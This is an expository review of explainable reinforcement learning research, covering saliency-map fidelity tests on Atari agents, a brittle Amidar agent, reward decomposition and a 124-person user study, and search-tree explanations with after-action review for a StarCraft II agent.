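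The other test starts with a completely covered screen and uncovers it 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, beginning with the pixels that the map marks as most important. If the map is faithful, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. The score is the area under the curve of that recovery, so higher is better. The researchers covered the screen either in black or with random pixels. They also measured two outputs. The Q-value depends largely on how good the situation is, while the advantage indicates how much better the chosen action is than the agent's usual prospects in that state. These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, with LIME left out:

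| Method | Q-value, black cover | Advantage, black cover | Q-value, random cover | Advantage, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Oregon State blur | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Every method did better than a random map when the cover was black, but several did worse when the cover was random. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map beat every method at recovering the advantage under a random cover. Much of this depends on the color a method itself uses to hide parts of the image. When the researchers switched Occlusion Sensitivity from black to gray, its Q-value score under a random cover rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its scores under a black cover fell to about the level of a random map.

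No method did well on all the measures. SARFA was best at showing what favored the chosen action, and Occlusion Sensitivity was best at showing what affected the agent's assessment of its overall situation. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at marked the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did, so someone who used only SARFA might never have thought to alter the score.

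The uncovering test also has a limitation, because a half-covered screen, like a blurred one, never occurs in the game. Fidelity is a weaker requirement than the one Atrey and colleagues set. The maps of the Pong agents could be entirely faithful to the network and still give viewers the wrong idea of how it plays.

### The Amidar agent that seemed to dodge

The Charles River team found a more basic problem with an Amidar agent trained by DQN. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) write that the agent seemed to escape its enemies with sophisticated tactics, such as hiding until they had passed or dodging into a nearby level. Removing one enemy should have made the game easier, but the agent did significantly worse on average, and worse still as the team removed more. The researchers inferred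 that it had been using the enemies as a signal for what to do next.

The team's university partners had studied this weakness in detail. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes states an agent normally encounters, states it could reach by playing differently, and valid game states that no sequence of moves from the usual start can produce. An agent may have memorized good moves for every state it can reach, so only the unreachable states clearly test whether it has learned something general. The researchers built their own version of Amidar to create such states.

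One changed version of the game began with a single line segment already filled in. This put the player, if anything, closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude. Filling in up to four segments, or starting the player somewhere else, caused the worst failures, in which the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering a single segment.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents on each one. Agents trained with filled segments earned 77% as much as the original agent did in the original game, and agents trained with random starting positions earned 90%. The original agent therefore did badly in these versions because of what it had learned. The evidence is weaker for missing enemies, because even an agent trained with some enemies missing earned only 14%.

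Two further findings later shaped the Charles River interface. The agent's estimates of its future reward were about right in ordinary games but always too high in altered ones, and the larger the overestimate, the worse the agent played. The researchers also compared altered states with training states using the activity in the network's last layer, and found that the states that caused the worst failures were the farthest from anything in training.

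Longer training slightly reduced the agent's ability to cope with changes, but more varied training improved it. An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode earned almost twice as much as the original in the altered games and did better in every condition.

This agent is hard to explain because "it avoids enemies" is false and no similarly simple rule is true. It seems to have learned something closer to a memorized routine, with the enemies as cues. A list of its moves would be accurate but would not help a user predict what happens once the routine no longer fits. A saliency map could correctly mark the enemies, since the agent's moves depend on them, and so strengthen the viewer's false belief that the agent is dodging them.

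Agents trained with other methods and on other games are brittle too. Blüml and colleagues made one change to each of 15 Atari games, usually one that should make the game easier, and tested agents on the changed versions. One change from their wider collection stops all the cars in Freeway, which makes crossing the road trivial. Over 120 people practiced an original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the 15 games. DQN and PPO agents did much worse on most of the changed games, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep RL methods, lost more than half of its performance on 10. These results show that agents trained with several methods can fail at changes that people can handle after a few minutes' practice, but not how common such failures are, because the researchers picked changes that they already knew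 would hurt most agents.

In a wider comparison on 17 games, SCoBots had the smallest overall loss, about 20%. These agents first identify the objects on the screen and then choose actions with a decision tree. Blüml and colleagues conclude that architecture affects an agent's ability to adapt more than the training algorithm does. But even agents that work with objects had large losses on most of the games where the change affected gameplay and not just colors.

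### An interface to show when the agent will fail

Since there was no general rule to explain, Druce, Harradon and Tittle set out to show users when they could rely on the Amidar agent. Their interface plots two numbers as the game goes on, rather than explaining individual moves. Both numbers are based on findings by Witty and colleagues.

The value-estimate error compares the future reward the agent expects with what it actually goes on to receive, and adds up the differences from the current moment to the end of the episode:

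VEE = Σ |Q(sₜ, a) − V(sₜ)|

Here Q is the agent's estimate at time t and V is the actual discounted reward from then on. In an invented example with three steps left, the agent's estimates are 10, 8 and 5 and the actual values are 9, 4 and 0, so the error is 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. A large error suggests that the agent has badly misjudged its situation. Calculating the error requires finishing the episode, so an operator could not have this number during a real mission.

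The other number is the distance to the nearest training sample:

DNTS = min ‖F(s*) − F(s)‖²

F(s) is the list of activation values in the network's second-to-last layer for the current state, and the minimum is over all the stored training states s*. The researchers compare activations because comparing pixels would miss what matters in the game. Moving the player one step changes about as many pixels as moving it to the far side of the board.

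Users need to see both the error and the state's distance from the training data. A small error far from the training data is better evidence that the agent has learned something general than a small error in a familiar state, where a memorized routine may still work. But the distance depends on the network's representation, so a new state can look familiar if that representation leaves out an important difference.

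A short text below the graph puts the two numbers into words. What-if panels show how the agent would do if someone added a line segment, filled one in, or moved the player. A panel has a green border if the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual reward and a red one if it would earn less. The panels come close to answering the operator's real question, but they don't show the effect of removing an enemy, which is how the team had noticed the problem.

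The team tested the interface with 18 people. One group had the full interface and about 15 minutes of training on it. The other saw only the game and had less than five minutes of training. Everyone watched three agents that had trained on different versions of Amidar, then answered questionnaires using a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
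| User acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | .03 |
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | .058 |

Druce and colleagues report a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance in their abstract, but they state in the results section that the difference in trust was not significant. The p-value of .058 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same figures would give about .12.

The gain in acceptance doesn't show that people were more willing to accept the agent. All four acceptance questions are about the interface, such as whether it helps a person understand how the player will perform in different game conditions. One group had panels on this subject and the other had a plain video, so a large difference is unsurprising.

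More trust was also probably not the right goal. The team built the interface because the agent was brittle, and a user who understood this might reasonably trust the agent less. An operator's trust should rise and fall with the agent's actual performance, and an average rating cannot measure whether it does.

The prediction task was a better test. Participants looked at 36 still frames and predicted how well each of the three agents would do. The group with explanations scored only slightly higher. The researchers called the result inconclusive and acknowledged that users had perhaps not formed a significantly better mental model. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

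## Reward decomposition and the 124-person study

A Q-value combines all the gains and losses an agent expects from an action into one number. Reward decomposition splits that number into named types of reward, so that people can compare two actions type by type. A saliency map shows which parts of the screen affect the agent's choice, but not what the agent expects to gain or lose by it. The Oregon State team developed reward decomposition as a form of explanation and then tested it on 124 people, with and without saliency maps.

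### A separate Q-value for each type of reward

Designers often put an agent's reward together from several parts. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of the video game Dota 2, where one agent's reward was the sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth. Ordinarily, the agent receives only the sum. With reward decomposition, it receives a list of numbers, one for each type of reward, and learns a separate Q-function for each. Q꜀(s, a) is its estimate of the future discounted reward of type c alone if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The usual Q-value is the total:

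Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

The predicted points of each type add up to an action's total because summing the agent's future points by type gives the same result as summing them turn by turn. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total.

Other researchers had already split up rewards to make agents learn faster. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used the idea to explain agents' choices. In the programs they studied, the programmer leaves some decisions to RL and labels each reward with its type. Their test problem has an agent collecting fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random, with one reward type for each of eight fruit locations and a ninth for lightning. The ordinary Q-values showed only that the agent preferred to move right, while the nine separate values also showed which fruit it expected to collect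 and how much it expected to lose to lightning.

Here is an invented example from a strategy game, with three types of reward and two possible actions:

| Type of reward | Action A | Action B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy damaged | +40 | +30 | +10 |
| Enemy destroyed | +60 | +20 | +40 |
| Friend damaged | −45 | −10 | −35 |
| Total | 55 | 40 | +15 |

The agent chooses A. An interface can show the numbers for each action as a row of reward bars, pointing up for gains and down for losses. A viewer can then see that the agent predicts more harm to its friends from A, but that this is outweighed because A is more likely to destroy an enemy.

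### The smallest set of reasons

The last column of the table shows the reward difference explanation, which Erwig and colleagues introduced. It lists one action's advantage or disadvantage over another for each type of reward. Three numbers are easy to take in, but an agent with ten or twenty reward types would produce a long list, much of it unimportant. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons needed to account for the agent's preference. It has a positive and a negative part.

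1. Add up the disadvantages of A. Here the only one is "friend damaged", so the total is 35.
2. Take the advantages of A, starting with the largest, until their sum exceeds that total. "Enemy destroyed" is worth 40, which is already enough. This is the positive part.
3. Add up the advantages chosen in step 2, leaving out the smallest. With only one advantage, this leaves 0.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds the figure from step 3. "Friend damaged", at 35, does so. This is the negative part.

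The single reason for choosing A is therefore "enemy destroyed", and the critical reason against it is "friend damaged". "Enemy damaged" is left out because the agent would prefer A even without it.

Steps 3 and 4 matter more when an action needs several advantages to outweigh its disadvantages. Suppose the differences are +30, +25, −40 and −5. The disadvantages total 45, so both advantages, which total 55, are necessary. Without the smaller advantage, only 30 would remain. The disadvantage of 40 alone exceeds this, which shows why one advantage was not enough, so the disadvantage of 5 can be left out. If an action is better in every respect, both parts are empty.

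In the fruit problem, Erwig and colleagues used an earlier definition with only the positive part. A single fruit, worth 0.14, was enough to explain why moving right was better than moving left, because it outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. Explaining why moving right was better than moving up took three fruits, worth a total of 0.22 against disadvantages of 0.20. In the great majority of comparisons, one reason was enough. The explanations were therefore short, but the team did not test whether people found them useful.

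The explanation also depends on how the designer divides the rewards, so a reason may look decisive partly because its category is broad. If the designer of the strategy game had split "enemy destroyed" into forts (+22) and towns (+18), neither would exceed 35, and the explanation would need both, even though the agent's choice would be the same.

### How the agent learns the bars

For the bars to be useful, each has to show what will happen under the policy the agent actually uses. This is harder than it sounds, because the agent updates every estimate using its estimate for the next turn:

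Q꜀(s, a) ← Q꜀(s, a) + α [r꜀ + γ Q꜀(s′, a′) − Q꜀(s, a)]

Here r꜀ is the reward of type c just received, and a′ is an action in the next state, s′. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a′.

An earlier method, HRA, chooses a′ separately for each type by taking the best action for that type. Suppose the agent could next go for gold worth 10 or treasure worth 15, but not both. HRA would update the gold estimate as if the agent went for the gold, and the treasure estimate as if it went for the treasure. The total would then include 25 points, although the agent can get at most 15.

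This error caused an HRA agent to fail in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. The total Q-values showed only that moving right had the highest value. The separate values showed that the agent predicted extra gold after any move that kept the episode going, while moving up to the treasure would end the episode.

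Decomposed SARSA, the method Anderson and colleagues used for their agent, takes a′ to be the action the agent takes next during training, which keeps the types consistent with one another. SARSA is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training, including the random moves it makes to explore. Developers normally switch off those moves after training, so the bars describe a slightly different policy from the one in use. Making fewer random moves during training does not solve the problem, because the bars must also be accurate for actions the agent rarely chooses, and the agent has to try those actions to learn about them.

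The third method, decomposed reward Q-learning, updates the estimate for every reward type using the action with the highest total Q-value. It is off-policy, so the agent can explore at random while learning the value of a policy without random moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action often enough, each type's estimate converges to the correct value for the best policy. They also adapted the method to neural networks, for which the proof doesn't hold.

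Cliffworld is small enough that the researchers could calculate the correct values and compare them with what the agents had learned. The off-policy agent's estimates were almost exact, and HRA's were far off. The SARSA-style agent also did very well, so random moves do not always have a large effect, but they caused a noticeable error in the 124-person study.

The researchers also used reward bars to inspect agents that land a simulated spacecraft. Two agents landed safely, but their bars near the landing pad showed that their choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points a designer adds to guide learning, and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. The HRA agent crashed. Its bars showed that it avoided firing the engine partly to save fuel, and they showed large positive values for types of reward that could only be negative. The team traced these values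 to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small errors early in training that later updates amplified. Nobody would have noticed the error from the total value alone, because a total can be positive for many reasons.

These are good examples of debugging by experts who knew what the values should be. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended decomposition to actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and value estimates together, and used it to help developers revise their agents. However, an operator who did not build the agent may not know that a bar is impossible or that a penalty is suspiciously small.

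### What the bars leave out

Someone has to name the reward types before training starts. This is easy when the reward already consists of labeled parts, but a reward of one point for winning and nothing otherwise has no such parts. The labels also limit what a user can learn. If a single type covers all damage to friends, its bar cannot show which friend is in danger.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to do some of this work. The model reads the program code for an agent's reward, identifies the meaningful parts, and rewrites the code to return each part separately. A second language model checks the result. The system then simulates the consequences of an action and adds up each type of reward, so developers don't need to retrain the agent. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated controller for four connected water tanks. It still requires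 a reward with distinguishable parts and a simulator, which real applications may not have.

Reward bars are also forecasts, and they may be wrong. The Amidar agent, for instance, consistently overestimated its future reward in altered games. Splitting such an overestimate by reward type would give the user more detail without making the estimate more accurate. Each bar combines all the expected reward from the next turn to the end of the game, so it does not show when a gain or loss will come. A later method splits expected reward by time step. Towers and colleagues found that people using it identified a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

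Researchers still use reward decomposition despite these limits. Saulières lists several teams that have combined it with other explanations, including summaries of a whole policy. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) presents it as a way to explain agents that manage wireless networks.

### How the study worked

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars in the four-quadrant game they had built for the purpose. Their agent had six types of reward, for damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. It estimated each type with a separate small neural network. With four possible targets, each decision had 24 bars.

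The researchers made saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its size, its health, or whether it was a friend or an enemy, and measuring the effect on the agent's estimates. This produced five maps, one for each kind of change. The saliency maps for Atari agents came from blurring patches of the screen instead.

The team recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half were engineering students, and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with real-time strategy games. The researchers ran 55 sessions of up to six people and randomly assigned each session to one of four groups, according to *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer journal article on the same study.

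| Group | Explanation shown after each decision | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None, only the agent's action and its result | 31 |
| Saliency | One row of five saliency maps | 31 |
| Rewards | Reward bars for every possible target | 32 |
| Both | Reward bars and four rows of saliency maps | 30 |

After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they first saw only the map, clicked on the object they thought the agent would attack, and wrote why. Then they saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

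This order made the prediction task hard. The explanation of a decision could not help participants predict that decision, so they had to learn something from earlier explanations that also applied to a new map. DARPA's intended user would face the same problem.

### Describing the agent

Researchers scored each description against a list of 18 ideas. Four basic ideas were worth 25% each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers gave a little extra credit for subtler insights and deducted a few points for mistakes.

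The group that saw both explanations did significantly better than the control group (p = .005). The published figures imply a substantial average gap of about 23 points. Reward bars also made a significant difference when everyone who had seen them was compared with everyone who hadn't (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps showed a weaker effect that was not significant (p = .086).

Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both reward bars and saliency maps to improve significantly on the control group. That doesn't establish that both are better than reward bars alone, since neither paper reports a direct comparison between those two groups. The group with both also saw four times as many saliency maps as the saliency group, so its advantage may come partly from the extra maps.

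The scoring probably favored the reward bars too. The tutorial introduced them as the AI's prediction of its future score, and one of the four basic points was that the agent tries to maximize its score. Of the participants who saw reward bars, 36 (58%) made this point, compared with 10 (16%) of the others. That difference alone would raise the average for those who saw bars by about 10 points. Knowing that the agent tries to maximize its score is part of understanding it, but the interface nearly gave participants that answer.

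Gaming experience correlated with better descriptions in the control group (0.44) and the saliency group (0.31), but not in the groups that saw reward bars. Perhaps the bars gave novices information that experienced players could work out for themselves. Only 27 participants lacked gaming experience, though, so this explanation is tentative at best.

### The fear of hitting friends

Eight people noticed a flaw that the researchers called the agent's paranoia. The bars often showed large expected losses from harming friends, even for attacks on enemies, though the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend unless it had no other option. One participant wrote that the agent appeared to be afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts.

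All eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the two groups that saw them is about 0.3%. The result is not surprising, since someone without the bars could hardly have seen the expected losses. It shows that the bars can reveal an error in an agent's estimates to people with no training in AI, but 54 of the 62 people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw.

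Anderson and colleagues traced it to on-policy learning. During training, the agent sometimes picked a target at random, and that target could be a friend. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent makes 10% of its moves at random, half of all targets are friends, and attacking a friend loses 100 points. On each later turn, the agent has a 5% chance of attacking a friend by accident, an average loss of 5 points. Over the next five turns, with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss is about 18 points. After training, the random moves stop and no longer cause these accidents, but the agent's estimate remains at about −18.

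An action that keeps the agent alive longer exposes it to more of these imaginary losses, which may help explain why the agent went on suicide missions when its health ran low. The participant with the highest-scoring description reasoned similarly, writing that the agent expected to be left with only allies to attack, gave a positive value to its own destruction, and so picked the largest and healthiest enemy to take the most damage.

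The bars correctly showed the estimates that determined the agent's choice, but they could mislead a user who took them as a forecast of events. That user would have expected the agent to start attacking its friends, which it almost never did. Off-policy training, which members of the same team proposed that year, should remove this error.

### Predicting the next move

The reward bars had no consistent effect on how well people predicted the agent's actions. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved during the session. The agent chose among four quadrants, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

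| Decisions | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Mostly obvious choices | At least 75% of the control group was right |
| 6, 9, 11 | Explanations seemed to get in the way | The control group did best and the group with both did worst |
| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | The group with both did best, but no group beat guessing |
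| 4, 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank | The groups with reward bars did best, but no group beat guessing |

The strongest evidence for reward bars comes from the tanks. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy on the map, but most people expected it to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, as a human player might. Some participants who had seen the bars reasoned that destroying a fort would bring more points. On decision 4, only 19 of the 124 people predicted correctly, and 13 of those 19 had seen reward bars. Since half of all participants had seen the bars, nine or ten would be expected even if the bars had no effect.

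Reward bars could also draw attention away from something important. Everyone in the rewards group got decision 10 wrong. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent's own health was crucial there, which saliency maps could have shown. In the journal version, they analyzed the reasons people gave for their predictions. Those in the rewards group mentioned the current state of the game for 9.1 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with 11.6 in the control group. Instead, they often tried to predict the next explanation by working out which target would have the tallest bars. They did this 3.5 times on average, compared with once in the saliency group. This did not reliably lead them to the right target, although it is a sensible way to reason about an agent that maximizes its score.

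Decision 6 shows how someone with a mostly accurate rule for an agent's behavior can still mispredict it if they don't know the exceptions. The agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. A participant in the control group predicted this, citing that enemy's low health. A participant who had seen both explanations predicted a different target, partly because the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). Yet the researchers' scoring treated the second participant's rule as correct about the agent's general habits, and deducted points for the misconception that it targets weak enemies.

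The researchers did not combine the 14 decisions into one test, because they thought the effects in different situations would cancel out. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn when each explanation helps. But a user who doesn't know what kind of situation is coming next would experience all of those effects, and if they cancel out, the explanations have not made the agent more predictable overall. Some of the variation may also be due to chance. With about 30 people in each group, the standard errors reached almost 10 percentage points, and the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the results.

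### The effort of using both explanations

The group with both explanations ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4%), compared with 10 (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined. At every decision, seeing both explanations also added more time than the sum of the time added by reward bars alone and by saliency maps alone.

The journal version reports how demanding participants found the task, using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that has people rate mental effort, time pressure and similar demands on a 21-point scale. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only the maps (p = .007), a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation.

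The group with both explanations also felt more time pressure than the sum of the two separate effects would predict (p = .015), but this result is less secure. The test treats the predicted value as exact, although it comes from the averages of three other groups, each with its own margin of error. The group with both explanations also saw four rows of saliency maps instead of one, so the additional pressure may come from the number of maps rather than from having to combine two kinds of explanation.

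Anderson and colleagues recommend letting users ask for an explanation when they need one. This would spare people the effort on easy decisions, where the control group did well without help. It would be less useful on decision 4, where most people were wrong and many thought they had a good reason for their prediction, because users who don't realize a case is difficult have no reason to ask.

In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (2021), Dodge, Anderson and colleagues look back on the study and judge that reward bars helped more with prediction than saliency maps did. However, they describe the results in every group as highly inconsistent. They came to suspect that people struggled to form a coherent mental model because the agent had no coherent model of its own. For their next studies, they built a model-based agent.

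## Search trees and after-action review in a StarCraft II game

In the 124-person study, a person who doubted one of the agent's reward bars had nothing further to check. Dodge and colleagues speculate that people could not form a coherent model of the agent because it had none itself. If so, an agent with its own model should be easier to explain. To pursue this idea, the Oregon State team built a new game and an agent that plans ahead using its own predictions.

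### Two lanes and three kinds of troops

In Tug of War, which runs on the StarCraft II engine, two AI players compete on a map with a top lane and a bottom lane. Each player has one base in each lane. A game lasts up to 40 rounds of 30 seconds. Before each round, both players receive 100 minerals, the game's currency, and can buy buildings in one of the lanes. Each building produces one fighter at the start of every round. The fighters march toward the enemy base and attack whatever they meet, and the players cannot steer them.

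| Troops | Price of a building | Effective against |
|---|---|---|
| Marines | 50 | Immortals |
| Banelings | 75 | Marines |
| Immortals | 200 | Banelings |

A player can also buy up to three pylons, each adding 75 minerals to the player's income per round. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player whose base has the lowest health loses.

The rules are simple, but a player can have many options. Leaving pylons aside, a player with 200 minerals has 21 possible purchases, and one with 1,000 minerals has 715. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of options between tens and tens of thousands.

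### How the agent chooses

The agent has three learned components. A transition model predicts the state of the game 30 seconds later, given what both players buy. An action ranker quickly estimates how good each purchase is. A value function estimates the probability of winning from a given state. The agent combines them in a look-ahead search:

1. The ranker scores every purchase the agent can afford, and the agent keeps the best 20.
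2. The ranker scores the opponent's purchases in the same way, and the agent keeps the best 10.
3. The transition model predicts the next state for each of the 200 combinations.
4. From each predicted state, the agent repeats the process with five of its own purchases and three of the opponent's. This gives 3,000 possible states one minute ahead.
5. The value function estimates the agent's chance of winning from each of those states.
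6. The agent works backward through the tree, assuming that the opponent always makes the purchase that is worst for the agent, and picks the purchase with the best result.

The last step is a minimax search, which rates each purchase by its worst outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one purchase gives the agent a 90% chance of winning if the opponent reinforces the top lane but only 40% if it reinforces the bottom. Another purchase gives 70% and 60%. The search rates the two purchases at 40% and 60%, so the agent makes the second.

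The ranker and the value function use the same neural network. The team trained it with the reward decomposition method from its earlier work, but here the decomposed parts are eight probabilities, one for each way the game can end. Any of the four bases can be destroyed, or can have the lowest health after 40 rounds. The agent learned by playing against earlier versions of itself, and Lam and colleagues thought it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

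The Tug of War agent resembles AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go. However, AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, while the Tug of War agent has to learn to predict what happens next from recorded games. Its model of the game can therefore be wrong, and people can use the search tree to find the errors.

### One decision in the tree display

A user watches a replay, pauses it at a decision and opens the agent's search tree. Lam and colleagues use decision 20 of one game as an example. A small map at the left shows the current state, with the troops in each part of each lane. The top row shows the sequence that the search rates highest. In it, the agent buys one marine building and one immortal building in the top lane and predicts that the opponent will add five marine buildings there. To the right are the predicted map at decision 21, another pair of purchases,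 and the predicted map at decision 22. From there, the agent estimates an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the opponent's top base.

Other rows show alternatives. The agent's fourth-best purchase leads to an estimate of 84.0%, so the choice among the top four made little difference to the agent's estimate. Users can also check the top row against the replay, which they could not do with reward bars. The replay soon shows whether the opponent bought five marine buildings.

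Dodge and colleagues call the full search tree a "sound and complete" explanation of a decision. Everything in the tree contributed to the search, and the tree omits nothing the search used, so a patient person could recompute the agent's choice by hand. But the tree is sound and complete only for the search, and it doesn't show how a neural network produced the figure of 88.8%. A participant in one of the team's studies asked where the percentages came from, which the display didn't show.

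The full tree is also far too large to read. It has about 3,200 predicted states, each with 48 troop counts, or more than 150,000 numbers, not counting buildings and base health. The display therefore starts with the top row and lets the user open others, so the user sees only part of the tree.

Someone looking for mistakes doesn't need to read the whole tree, though, since a single impossible prediction reveals a flaw. Five of the people who had built the agent or its software spent about four hours looking through games it had lost. In one tree, a damaged base regained health, which the rules do not allow. In another, the opponent had immortals but no building that could produce them. The group then wrote a script to check six lost games for rising base health, and found that the agent had made this error shortly before losing in four of them. They suggested that the agent had seen too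 few badly damaged bases late in training, because by then it usually won.

This is close to what an operator would want to know, since it suggests when the agent's predictions are least reliable. But these experts were examining their own system and had to rely largely on intuition to decide where to look.

### The full tree against a single level

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, tested the display with 22 students who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Eleven could explore the tree, while the other 11 saw only the current state and the value of each purchase, which is all a model-free agent could provide. Both groups predicted what would happen at seven points in a game, watched the result, studied the explanation for two minutes and answered the same questions.

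The researchers produced the "model-free" display by cutting the same agent's tree down to one level, so both groups saw identical decisions. This would have been very hard to arrange with two separately trained agents. The study therefore tested whether people benefit from seeing an agent's predictions, which is only part of the original hypothesis, rather than comparing two kinds of agent.

The team counted explanation-informed statements, meaning remarks about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the display.

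| Type of statement | Model-free display | Model-based display |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: reads something off the display | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion about the agent | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report: points out a flaw or something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 people with the model-based display made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 with the model-free display. In all four bug reports from the model-free group, people questioned the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent its remaining minerals, whereas some people with the full tree identified false predictions, such as a wrong number of marines.

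This small qualitative study shows that people without AI training can use a search tree to spot an agent's false prediction, and how they do it. It cannot show how common this would be or how large the benefit is. Even the difference between ten people and five could be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about .06). The 68 statements are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they came from only 15 people and some responses counted toward more than one type.

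The totals also partly reflect what was on the screen. People who are shown no predictions can hardly report a false one, and a larger display gives people more to talk about. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis provides little information about whether participants' understanding was accurate or useful.

Many participants barely explored the display. In the 21 usable screen recordings, ten people only panned and zoomed, so the only explanation they saw was the rows that were open at the start. Among the 15 participants who answered a workload questionnaire, those with the model-based display reported less mental demand (a median of 11, against 14.5) but more frustration (9 against 3).

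### The seven steps

Watching people use these displays, the team realized that users had to invent a method for understanding the agent while also trying to understand it. The US Army had faced a similar problem in assessing soldiers, and in the 1970s it devised the after-action review, a structured discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, adapted it into after-action review for AI (AAR/AI), in which a facilitator guides one person through seven steps.

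| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | The facilitator explains the game and how the assessment will work. |
| 2. Explain the objectives | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve. |
| 3. What was supposed to happen? | The user says what they think should happen next. |
| 4. What happened? | The user watches and describes the result. |
| 5. Why did it happen? | The user gives their own reasons, then sees the agent's explanation and reconsiders. |
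| 6. Learn from the decision | The user says what they would change and whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them. |
| 7. Learn from the session | The user looks back over all the decisions. |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision or short run of decisions. In the Army's version, the third step refers to the commander's plan, which everyone can look up. AAR/AI replaces that plan with the user's own expectation.

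Users therefore have to commit to a prediction before they see the answer. Dodge and colleagues wanted them to second-guess the agent instead of passively accepting its actions. They also drew on education research showing that students learn more when they explain material to themselves. AAR/AI uses predictions to make users think, whereas a prediction task uses them to measure understanding.

Mai and colleagues first tried the process with 11 students, who thought aloud while reviewing a game with a paper version of the tree. Many said the questions kept their thinking organized, and only one said the process did not help. Some found the questions repetitive. Several students still became mistakenly convinced that the agent, which looked only two rounds ahead, was following a long-term plan. One of them described "a whole game plan from the beginning".

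### Finding ten known flaws

These early studies could not show what the review added because every participant used it. *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment with 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games and had never taken an AI class. The researchers assigned each person by coin flip to AAR/AI (33 people) or a comparison group (32). Everyone watched the same game, knew that the agent would lose, and looked for problems in the same search trees at two decisions.

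Those trees contained ten known flaws. In one, the opponent had only one building for immortals, but the agent predicted that two immortals would appear. In another, the agent estimated a 0.1% chance of winning if it bought two marine buildings, but a chance of more than 99% if it bought one. All ten flaws had occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine because people in trial runs rarely spotted the subtler ones.

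The two groups followed different procedures:

| Stage | AAR/AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Predicted what the agent would buy | Predicted what the agent would buy |
| After the move | Said what happened, why, and what they would change | Said what happened |
| Searching the tree | Had to finish one row before starting another | Could move around freely |
| Reporting a problem | Marked it, said what was wrong, why, and what should change, and could add a label | Marked it, rated it and described it |

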